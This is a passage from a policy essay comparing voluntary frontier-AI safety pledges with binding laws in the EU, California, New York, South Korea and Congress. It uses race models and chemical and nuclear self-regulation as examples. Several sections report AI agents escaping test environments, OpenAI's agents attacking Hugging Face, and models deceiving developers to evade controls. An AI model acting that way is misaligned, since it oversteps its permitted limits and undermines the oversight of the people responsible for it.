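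The line between a duty and a method isn't always clear, though. The panel also wanted developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. That sounds like a duty, but Anthropic considers it a poor method. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company wrote to the governor in October to oppose any requirement to build "kill switches" for entire models. Anthropic thinks disabling the one agent causing trouble, or cutting off a particular customer, would be more effective.

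In the same letter, Anthropic supported letting the government ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. A company that knows as much about these models as anyone therefore accepts a legal limit on releasing dangerous ones, but objects to California's government making engineering decisions. The argument from companies' knowledge seems to justify keeping technical detail out of statutes, but not relying on voluntary commitments alone.

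### Experiment

Nobody knows which safety practices work best, and a law that imposed one practice everywhere would make it harder to find out. Under a pledge, each company can try its own approach, and lawmakers can later adopt whatever proved useful. Wang and colleagues, who are generally critical of voluntary measures, list this freedom to pilot different approaches as one of the measures' advantages. They add that companies can then pursue goals other than minimising legal risk.

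Wildeford thinks a practice has to work in a voluntary setting before lawmakers can safely require it. He describes a sequence in which one company adopts an internal policy, as Anthropic did, and then several companies make a joint pledge like the one in Seoul. As companies learn how to meet the pledge, their methods become common practice. If too few companies follow that practice, or it proves inadequate, lawmakers can make it compulsory and add to it.

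Common practice can also gain legal force without a new statute. When an American court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. Suppose most developers test their models for help with computer worms, one developer doesn't, and its model then helps someone write a destructive worm. The victims' lawyers could use the other companies' tests as evidence of carelessness, even if the developer had never signed a pledge. But a low common standard wouldn't fully protect the industry. In a well-known 1932 case, an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them at the time.

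Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where he says airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and federal rules later built on them. But Congress provided for federal licensing of pilots and aircraft in 1926, when American commercial aviation was only a few years old, so voluntary and binding standards developed together for most of the industry's history.

#### Who compares the results?

Lawmakers can learn from these experiments only if someone compares the results, and several speakers at the Paris summit in February 2025 doubted that anyone could. Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, quotes Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere, who said her company's response to the Seoul pledge covered privacy, security, data and languages, while others had concentrated on "more sci fi, long-term risks". She wished luck to the policymakers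 who would have to reconcile the responses. Lisa Soder of Interface, a policy research organisation, complained that the documents were full of phrases like "we may decide", and wanted to consider putting the commitments into legislation.

At the same event, Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish AI company Silo AI, supported voluntary commitments as a possible bridge between practice and legislation. But even he said that they gave developers yet another layer of complexity to deal with.

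A partial solution is to ask every company the same questions. Just before the summit, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a website where developers answer a standard questionnaire about the G7's code of conduct. The answers are public, so readers can compare them directly. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed in advance to submit theirs by 15 April 2025.

This helps readers compare what companies say they do, but lawmakers also need to know how well those practices work. Two developers might both report that they attack their own models to find weaknesses, even though one finds ten times as many as the other. Catastrophes are also so rare that a safeguard that prevented one would look the same as a safeguard that nobody ever needed. A useful comparison would have to rely on smaller failures, such as AI agents escaping from a test environment, and all the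 companies would have to count them the same way. They have little reason to agree on a measure that might make them look bad, so a government would probably have to require one.

Wildeford sees a further limit to writing safety rules after disasters. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911. A disaster caused by AI might be much larger, and a large enough one would leave nobody to write better rules. He also notes that the aviation industry had decades to turn its practices into law, while AI can go from guessing at random on a task to outperforming people within two or three years.

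### Reach and speed

Developers in several countries could produce a dangerous model, and governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty. The Seoul pledge covered companies on three continents six months after the first summit. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025.

Wildeford, writing from Paris, was encouraged that G42 of the United Arab Emirates had published a framework alongside the American companies. Wang and colleagues mention that voluntary frameworks also let a company follow one approach in several countries with different laws and politics.

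However, the pledge has reached more countries than published frameworks have. None of the three Chinese signatories appears on METR's list of companies with a published framework, and neither does Mistral, the only signatory from the European Union. The pledge has therefore produced little that anyone can check so far in the places where it would add most to American self-restraint. Defenders can reasonably reply that the signatures still give critics, employees and foreign governments a promise to cite, and that no law would have produced even this much from so many countries so soon. This reach is a reason to have a pledge, but not a reason to forgo national laws, since the two can coexist.

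Voluntary schemes aren't always quick either, especially when a government has to organise them. In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order the following afternoon. The draft deferred to the industry so much that it disclaimed any mandatory authority. A few last-minute phone calls still stopped it, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The White House released a version on 2 June, then missed its 1 August deadline for announcing the details, TechCentral.ie reported.

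### Cost

Supporters of voluntary frameworks fear that early rules will protect companies that are already large, because a company with 20 employees can't hire a compliance department as one with 20,000 can. They also fear that any delay caused by the rules will help foreign rivals. They argue that if companies can fit their precautions to their own size and schedule, a country gets some safety with less expense and delay.

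In Paris, Vice President Vance used the worry that regulation favors incumbents as an argument against regulation itself. Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the legal AI company Luminance, raised a similar worry, telling Computer Weekly that large AI companies may adjust quickly to regulation while smaller ones may not be able to. But she wanted start-ups to take part in the discussions about rules, and said that the big developers "can't be expected to mark their own homework".

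#### Meta's objection to review before release

The order of 2 June invites developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The Next Web (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on pre-release testing, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to provide early access. Meta was the only major American developer that had not joined.

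That August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "a close proactive collaboration" between laboratories and the government would be more productive than "a rigid process and review timeline" in all cases, according to TechCentral.ie. He warned that even a one-month delay could add "significant risk to American leadership" while foreign models advanced.

Zuckerberg was mainly concerned with *open-weight* models, whose weights the developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and modify them. On the day Meta released one called Muse Glimmer, he published a 14-page essay asking for lower barriers to such models in the United States. In a passage quoted by Business Standard in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, he objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power".

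Meta is objecting to a review that is already voluntary, so its argument goes further than opposing a law. The strength of that argument depends on the kind of model. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six or seven months behind the American frontier, so a one-month wait would use up about a sixth of the lead. The delays wouldn't accumulate if American companies kept working during the reviews, because releasing every model 30 days late would leave them 30 days behind their original schedule next year as well as this year. Zuckerberg's warning is more persuasive for open-weight models, where Chinese developers are already ahead and American companies have no lead to use up.

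An early check is most valuable for open-weight models. If a closed model has a dangerous fault, the company can fix or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But defenders sometimes need open models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because of restrictions on using closed models for cybersecurity.

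TechCentral.ie notes that the flexible rules Meta proposes for open models would give it a commercial advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg may still be right, but Meta's interest is a reason to look closely at the safeguard he offers instead. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect those directors. The administration nonetheless gave him much of what he wanted, telling developers in August that open-weight models would not go through the voluntary tests.

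#### Do voluntary schemes avoid the cost?

Small companies have complained about the voluntary review too. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear the review will entrench the leading companies' closed models, and that customers may come to see those models as "government-approved". A person familiar with an official briefing told Fortune that the scheme covers "state-of-the-art" models that present a "national-security risk", without clearly defining either term. A small developer therefore can't easily tell whether the scheme will cover its next model.

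Even a voluntary scheme can favour incumbents, while a law can protect small firms by exempting developers below a certain size or amount of computing power. Such a limit isn't perfect, because a young company that trains one very capable model could suddenly face the full set of duties. But if that model is as dangerous as those of larger rivals, it is hard to see why the company should have fewer duties. The cost of compliance is a reason to design rules carefully, in voluntary schemes as much as in laws.

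### A model of voluntary commitment

Another argument for letting companies choose whether to commit is mathematical. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) extends the race model from *To regulate or not*, in which a developer that skips precautions risks losing its winnings.

Two developers race to complete *W* steps and win a large prize, *B*. Each is either careful or reckless throughout the race. A careful developer pays a cost *c* in every round and moves at speed 1, while a reckless one pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, *s*. In each round they share a smaller benefit, *b*, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they tie. However, a reckless developer has a probability *p* of losing everything it has gained to a disaster.

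The paper's main examples use *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. These values give the following average payoffs per round:

| Chance of disaster | Each, if both are careful | Each, if both are reckless | Reckless developer with a careful rival | Careful developer with a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 51 | 38.5 | 76.2 | 0.6 |
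| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At a 20% risk, both developers do better if both are reckless, and the paper treats their risk-taking as useful innovation. At 50%, they would do better if both were careful, but each can gain by being reckless whatever the other does. At 90%, a developer no longer gains by being reckless against a careful rival. The middle range, where private and collective interests conflict, runs from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*), or from about 33% to 78% in this example. Han and colleagues argue that only this range needs governance.

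#### When sanctions do harm

Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy strategies that earn more. First they let careful developers punish any reckless rival by slowing it down. If punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, caution also becomes common at many risk levels below 33%, where recklessness would have earned everyone more. They call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing recklessness only when the risk is high enough, but nobody can measure the risk well when a technology is new.

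Next, they let developers agree before the race to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a developer that refuses can be reckless without punishment. This produces five strategies:

- commit and keep the promise, but never punish a cheat;
- refuse to commit, but be careful anyway;
- commit, then break the promise;
- refuse to commit, and be openly reckless;
- commit, keep the promise, and punish a partner who breaks it.

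When the risk is low, openly reckless developers take over. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers who punish cheats dominate, so most of the population is careful. When the risk is high, developers are careful without any agreement. The population therefore takes risks only when they are worthwhile, and no regulator has to know how high the risk is. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing.

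#### What the commitments depend on

In this model, "voluntary" means only that a developer can refuse to sign an agreement. A developer that signs faces a penalty for breaking it. If punishing a violator slows the punisher as much as the violator, some developers start to sign agreements and break them. Han and colleagues conclude that developers need an effective way to punish violators, perhaps by damaging their public reputation, and suggest that legal contracts could enforce the agreements.

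The Seoul pledge has no such penalty, and its signatories promised restraint whatever their competitors did. In the model, making the commitment conditional matters as much as the penalty. Developers who commit and keep their promises are careful only if their partner also commits, and reckless otherwise, so a developer can't gain by refusing to commit and exploiting a careful rival. Anthropic's February 2026 policy is slightly closer to the model because some of its promises to delay depend on what competitors do, but it involves no partner and no penalty. A law that let companies choose whether to sign a safety agreement and then enforced it on those that did would fit the paper's results better than any current pledge.

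The model also leaves out harm to the public, which makes recklessness look better than it would in reality. In the 20% row, two reckless developers together gain 21.2 more per round than two careful ones, or about 1,400 over a 67-round race. If the race carries a single 20% chance of a disaster that does more than about 7,100 in harm to outsiders, the expected harm is greater than the whole gain. That threshold is only 71% of the value of the prize, and a pandemic would do far more damage.

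For dangers of this kind, openly reckless developers may serve society only when the risk is very low. A company's freedom to refuse safety commitments is easier to defend when the company would bear most of the loss, for example if customers rejected a bad model.

Han and colleagues also note that a vaccine developer can't make money from its product until the authorities approve it, while the winner of an AI race can usually release its system and start earning. They leave this difference for future work. A law requiring approval before release would put AI companies in the same position as vaccine developers, since finishing first would be worth little without evidence of safety.

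### Two industries that tried it

Supporters of voluntary frameworks can draw on many past cases of industries regulating themselves. In the United States, chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies each started an ambitious self-regulation scheme after a disaster, with very different results.

#### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. It came from a pesticide plant owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Public trust in the whole chemical industry fell, and four years later its main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the programme's first years, however, the association didn't require outside inspections and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored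 the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on several thousand plants in the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that plants release. They weighted the releases by toxicity, compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, and tracked the results over time for members and non-members.

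King and Lenox found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join the programme, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that a scheme without explicit sanctions is vulnerable to opportunism, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Since companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't prove that membership slowed their improvement, but it gives no support to the claim that membership sped it up.

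Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found worse pollution at members' plants, but fewer accidents. A plausible explanation is that an accident can destroy a company's own plant, while its pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If something similar holds for AI, voluntary frameworks may do more to stop models from deleting customers' files than from helping someone build a biological weapon.

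Researchers could measure any of this only because Congress had required plants to report their releases, in a law it passed after Bhopal.

#### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led American nuclear operators to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how it works. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies regularly inspect each plant. The institute rates the plants on the results, and its president shares the ratings with the assembled chief executives, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face their peers. The industry's own insurer also considers the ratings.

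Rees thinks the institute substantially improved safety, and plants did have far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s. His evidence is weaker than King and Lenox's in one respect, because he relied largely on interviews and documents and had no non-members for comparison, every operator having joined. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules in those years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from each.

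In Rees's account, the institute's peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then pressed the company's board for changes at the top, and senior executives left.

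#### Which conditions AI shares

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | The nuclear institute | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Well over 100 | A few dozen | A handful at the frontier |
| Competition between them | Strong | Weak, since most had regional monopolies | Very strong |
| Inspection by outsiders | Not required | Regular, with ratings | By invitation |
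| Penalty within the scheme | No explicit one | Shame before other chief executives; pressure from the insurer | None |
| Regulator able to stop one company's work | For breaches of environmental law | Yes, plant by plant | Not in the United States, except under laws written for other purposes |
| Harm to all from one company's disaster | Considerable | Very great | Considerable |

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and each can seriously damage the others' reputations. After the attack on Hugging Face, politicians and the public turned against the whole industry, not only OpenAI. But a dissatisfied OpenAI customer can move to Anthropic, while a nuclear operator might have lost its operating licence after another operator's meltdown.

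Competition is probably the hardest difference between the nuclear and AI industries to overcome. A nuclear company in Ohio lost nothing by showing a colleague from Georgia how it trained its operators, but an AI developer that did the same might give away the methods behind its next product. Regular inspection is easier to copy. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could do similar work if they rated what they saw and shared the ratings.

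A public regulator would be the easiest of the missing conditions for a government to supply. The nuclear industry has a regulator that can shut down a plant, so its record doesn't prove that self-regulation works on its own.

### Before a law or instead of one

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wildeford also sees voluntary commitments as a step before regulation, calling the Paris frameworks "a beginning rather than an end". Dario Amodei agrees. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he said Anthropic had already taken many of the steps in his November proposals on its own.

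Other supporters favour a more lasting voluntary arrangement. Zuckerberg presents collaboration as better than a fixed review, not as preparation for one, and Londono at the Cato Institute welcomed the White House accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. A lasting arrangement needs a stronger argument than a temporary one. Ignorance about safeguards justifies waiting only until people know more, and companies' experiments are of little use to lawmakers who never intend to adopt the results. Cost might justify never passing a law, but only if even a well-designed one would cost more than the harm it prevented.

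People who want pledges first should be able to say what would show that it is time for a law. Wildeford partly does this, since he would legislate if companies didn't widely follow the best practice or if it proved inadequate. Moles told Computer Weekly, "I think we'll have to wait and see," an answer that a company could accept indefinitely because it sets no condition for a law.

*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes a pattern in which proposals for binding review become voluntary after contact with industry. It cites a Politico report that Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with Trump in mid-August. By early September the White House was considering two options. One would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and gets its money from the firms it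 oversees. The other would resemble the film industry's voluntary age ratings.

Constantin treats both FINRA and film ratings as self-regulation, but FINRA has much more power. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. It can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI body closely modeled on FINRA would have much of what made the nuclear institute effective. A studio, by contrast, can release a film without a rating. The accord that Trump and six companies signed at the end of September created neither a body like FINRA nor a ratings system.

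## What the laws now require

By December 2026, several governments had turned the disclosure parts of the Seoul pledge into law. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must assess severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. But no American state has enacted the pledge's promise to stop when the risk is too high, and in Europe that promise appears mainly in a code that companies can decline to sign. Congress is considering several ways to let the government stop a model but has passed none.

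The table compares the main laws with the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed bill in Congress.

| Law | Publish a framework | Follow it | Threshold set by whom | Report incidents | Outside audit | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Code: send it to the AI Office; publish a summary if needed | Code: yes | The company | Yes | Code: outside testing of models, with exceptions | Yes, the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
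| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | The company | Within 15 days | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | The company | Within 72 hours | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Yes | The company | Yes | Yearly from 2028 | No | Civil penalties |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No; report to the minister | No framework, but a duty to manage risk | The company | Must have a system for handling them | No | Minister can order a violation to stop | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
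| FRONTIER Act (bill only) | Yes | Yes | The company, within federal minimum rules | Within 72 hours | Yearly; continuous checks for the largest | Yes, the Commerce Secretary, in emergencies | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

### The European Union

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market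 then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's list of risks is longer than the one ministers gave in Seoul. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The EU has recently delayed other parts of the Act that cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, but it has not delayed these duties.

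The EU AI Act turns the Seoul promises to assess and reduce risk into legal duties. It doesn't mention safety frameworks or thresholds, which come from the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

#### The code's safety chapter

A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework, divides each systemic risk into tiers and decides in advance which tiers are unacceptable. It then assesses the model, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This is very close to the halt clause in the Seoul pledge, but improves on it by adding the safety margin. The company still chooses the tiers and judges the risk, but it has to send its reasoning to a regulator that can disagree.

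The code requires less publication than the Seoul pledge, so a company can comply with the code without fulfilling the pledge. A signatory must send its full framework to the AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral, for example, signed the code, but METR lists no published framework for the company.

The Commission's first list of companies that had signed the whole code included eight of the original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. None of the Chinese companies that made the Seoul pledge was on the list.

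Refusing to sign the code matters most for outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of the Act, told journalists in Lisbon in November that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act is less definite, since its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing" and adds "as appropriate", the phrase that weakened the same promise in Seoul. The code is stricter and requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta could argue that the Act lets it test its own models, and no court has yet ruled on the point.

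#### Powers and fines

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos without getting access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, much as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

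Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that an evaluation can include the model's source code, and ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. In serious cases, the Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. The AI Office was due to gain 38 more staff and has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

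A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion (3% of turnover) in Europe, but at most $1 million (0.002%) for a single violation in California.

#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Companies can face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

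On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO, she also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A legal duty to report can't fix that, because companies can only report incidents they notice.

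Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which might begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined a frontier developer under these rules.

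Any case must deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Both companies signed the code, which requires them to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. The code may help the Commission show what good practice looks like, but it can't widen the Act's scope because it is voluntary.

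### The American states

#### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each developer sets its own thresholds. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and, every three months, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can sue over a breach.

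California has made three of the Seoul promises binding: companies must publish a framework, set thresholds and follow the framework. Disputes like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the company and its critics interpreted the same sentence differently, could now go to court.

California's SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, but not for breaking every safety promise it has made. A company can therefore choose which document the law applies to. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for California and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy, which it had already separated from its legal duties.

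A company can change the framework that California law requires it to have. If the change is significant, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval. California has thus copied the provision in the Seoul pledge that lets a company loosen its thresholds if it explains why.

The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

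In 2026, California added two laws that deal more with auditors and verifiers than with developers. AB 1405 grew out of a plan for a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 out of a plan for the state to recognise private bodies that verify the safety of AI models. Such laws could help supply qualified auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, raises the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

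The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law into line with California's. California's legislature had passed a bill with a comparable ban and compulsory audits, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither the ban nor the audits. Legislators in both states therefore tried to enact something like the Seoul promise to stop, but neither final law includes it.

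Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all three require frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not. The Seoul pledge left outside checks optional.

### The two hosts of the pledge

South Korea and Britain have taken different approaches since they brokered the pledge. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. The government set a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and developers of models above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results of this work to the science ministry. The law doesn't require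 them to publish a framework or to name a level of risk they will not accept.

The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is less than a frontier developer might pay for a day of outside testing. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would fine anyone. The law gives Korean officials a right to information they didn't have under the pledge, but the fine seems unlikely to influence a decision to release a model.

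Britain, which started the summits, has no equivalent law and still relies on developers' cooperation. In July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, its new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026.

### The proposals in Congress

Four proposals deal directly with the companies covered by the Seoul pledge.

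| Proposal | Stage reached | Who would test or check | Power to block | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Auditors; licensed private verifiers for the largest developers | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Overrides state frontier safety rules |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | In dispute | Yes, with appeal to a federal court | Overrides them |
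| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House, November 2026 | The National Security Agency | Release generally depends on carrying out the agency's recommendations | Not a main feature |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | An outside reviewer | Emergency authority | States can go further |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Like the state laws, the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let each developer identify its own thresholds and require it to comply with the resulting framework. But a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Depending on how specific they were, these requirements could partly supply the common standard that governments never produced after Seoul.

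One of the bill's two kinds of outside check is an annual *compliance audit*, which would establish whether a large developer had followed its framework. The auditor could not have a financial stake in the developer or be paid according to the result, and would have access to staff and unredacted records. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the report. The White House accord specifies almost none of this.

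An *adequacy assessment* would evaluate whether the framework is good enough. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to do this. At least every six months, the organisation would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold or edit a bad report before the government saw it.

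The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is one of the few attempts in these texts to define acceptable risk, and it is odd because it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. A model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it passes if its benefits are worth $3 billion. A model with a 10% chance of the same damage has an expected loss of $20 billion, but it passes if its benefits are worth $25 billion. British nuclear regulation, in contrast, caps the risk however cheap the electricity would be. Those who benefit from a model may also be different from those a disaster would harm.

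The bill's definition of a reportable incident is better than California's because it counts any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. The bill also explicitly covers internal use, which avoids the argument the European Commission now faces.

A less noticeable provision could weaken the bill over time by letting the Commerce official raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build equally dangerous models. Some of those models could then fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

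#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the procedure described in the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a verifier who found such a risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days and renewable only on new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

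The company can't waive or rewrite this power to stop a model, but the power is narrower than the Seoul pledge. A developer that kept the pledge would stop as soon as it judged that a model's remaining risk was above its threshold, even if no disaster was imminent. The Secretary could act only against a present or impending danger. An official could find it hard to prove such a danger from a model that might help terrorists at some unknown time.

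The same section would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore limit the government's powers as well as add to them. It would probably stop officials from using export controls to suspend a model, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5, or at least force them to give a different reason. Developers would gain a hearing and a time limit, which should reassure people who fear that a broad kill switch would invite political abuse.

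#### The Senate draft

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would impose a *duty of care*, requiring companies to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block a model it judged unsafe.

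A duty of care differs from a duty to follow a framework, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still be careless. Under the Senate draft, a court could find that such a company had broken the law. But a developer wouldn't know exactly what the law required until regulators or judges had decided some cases.

By mid-September, the senators had not published a text or agreed on who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test their models.

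#### Review by the National Security Agency

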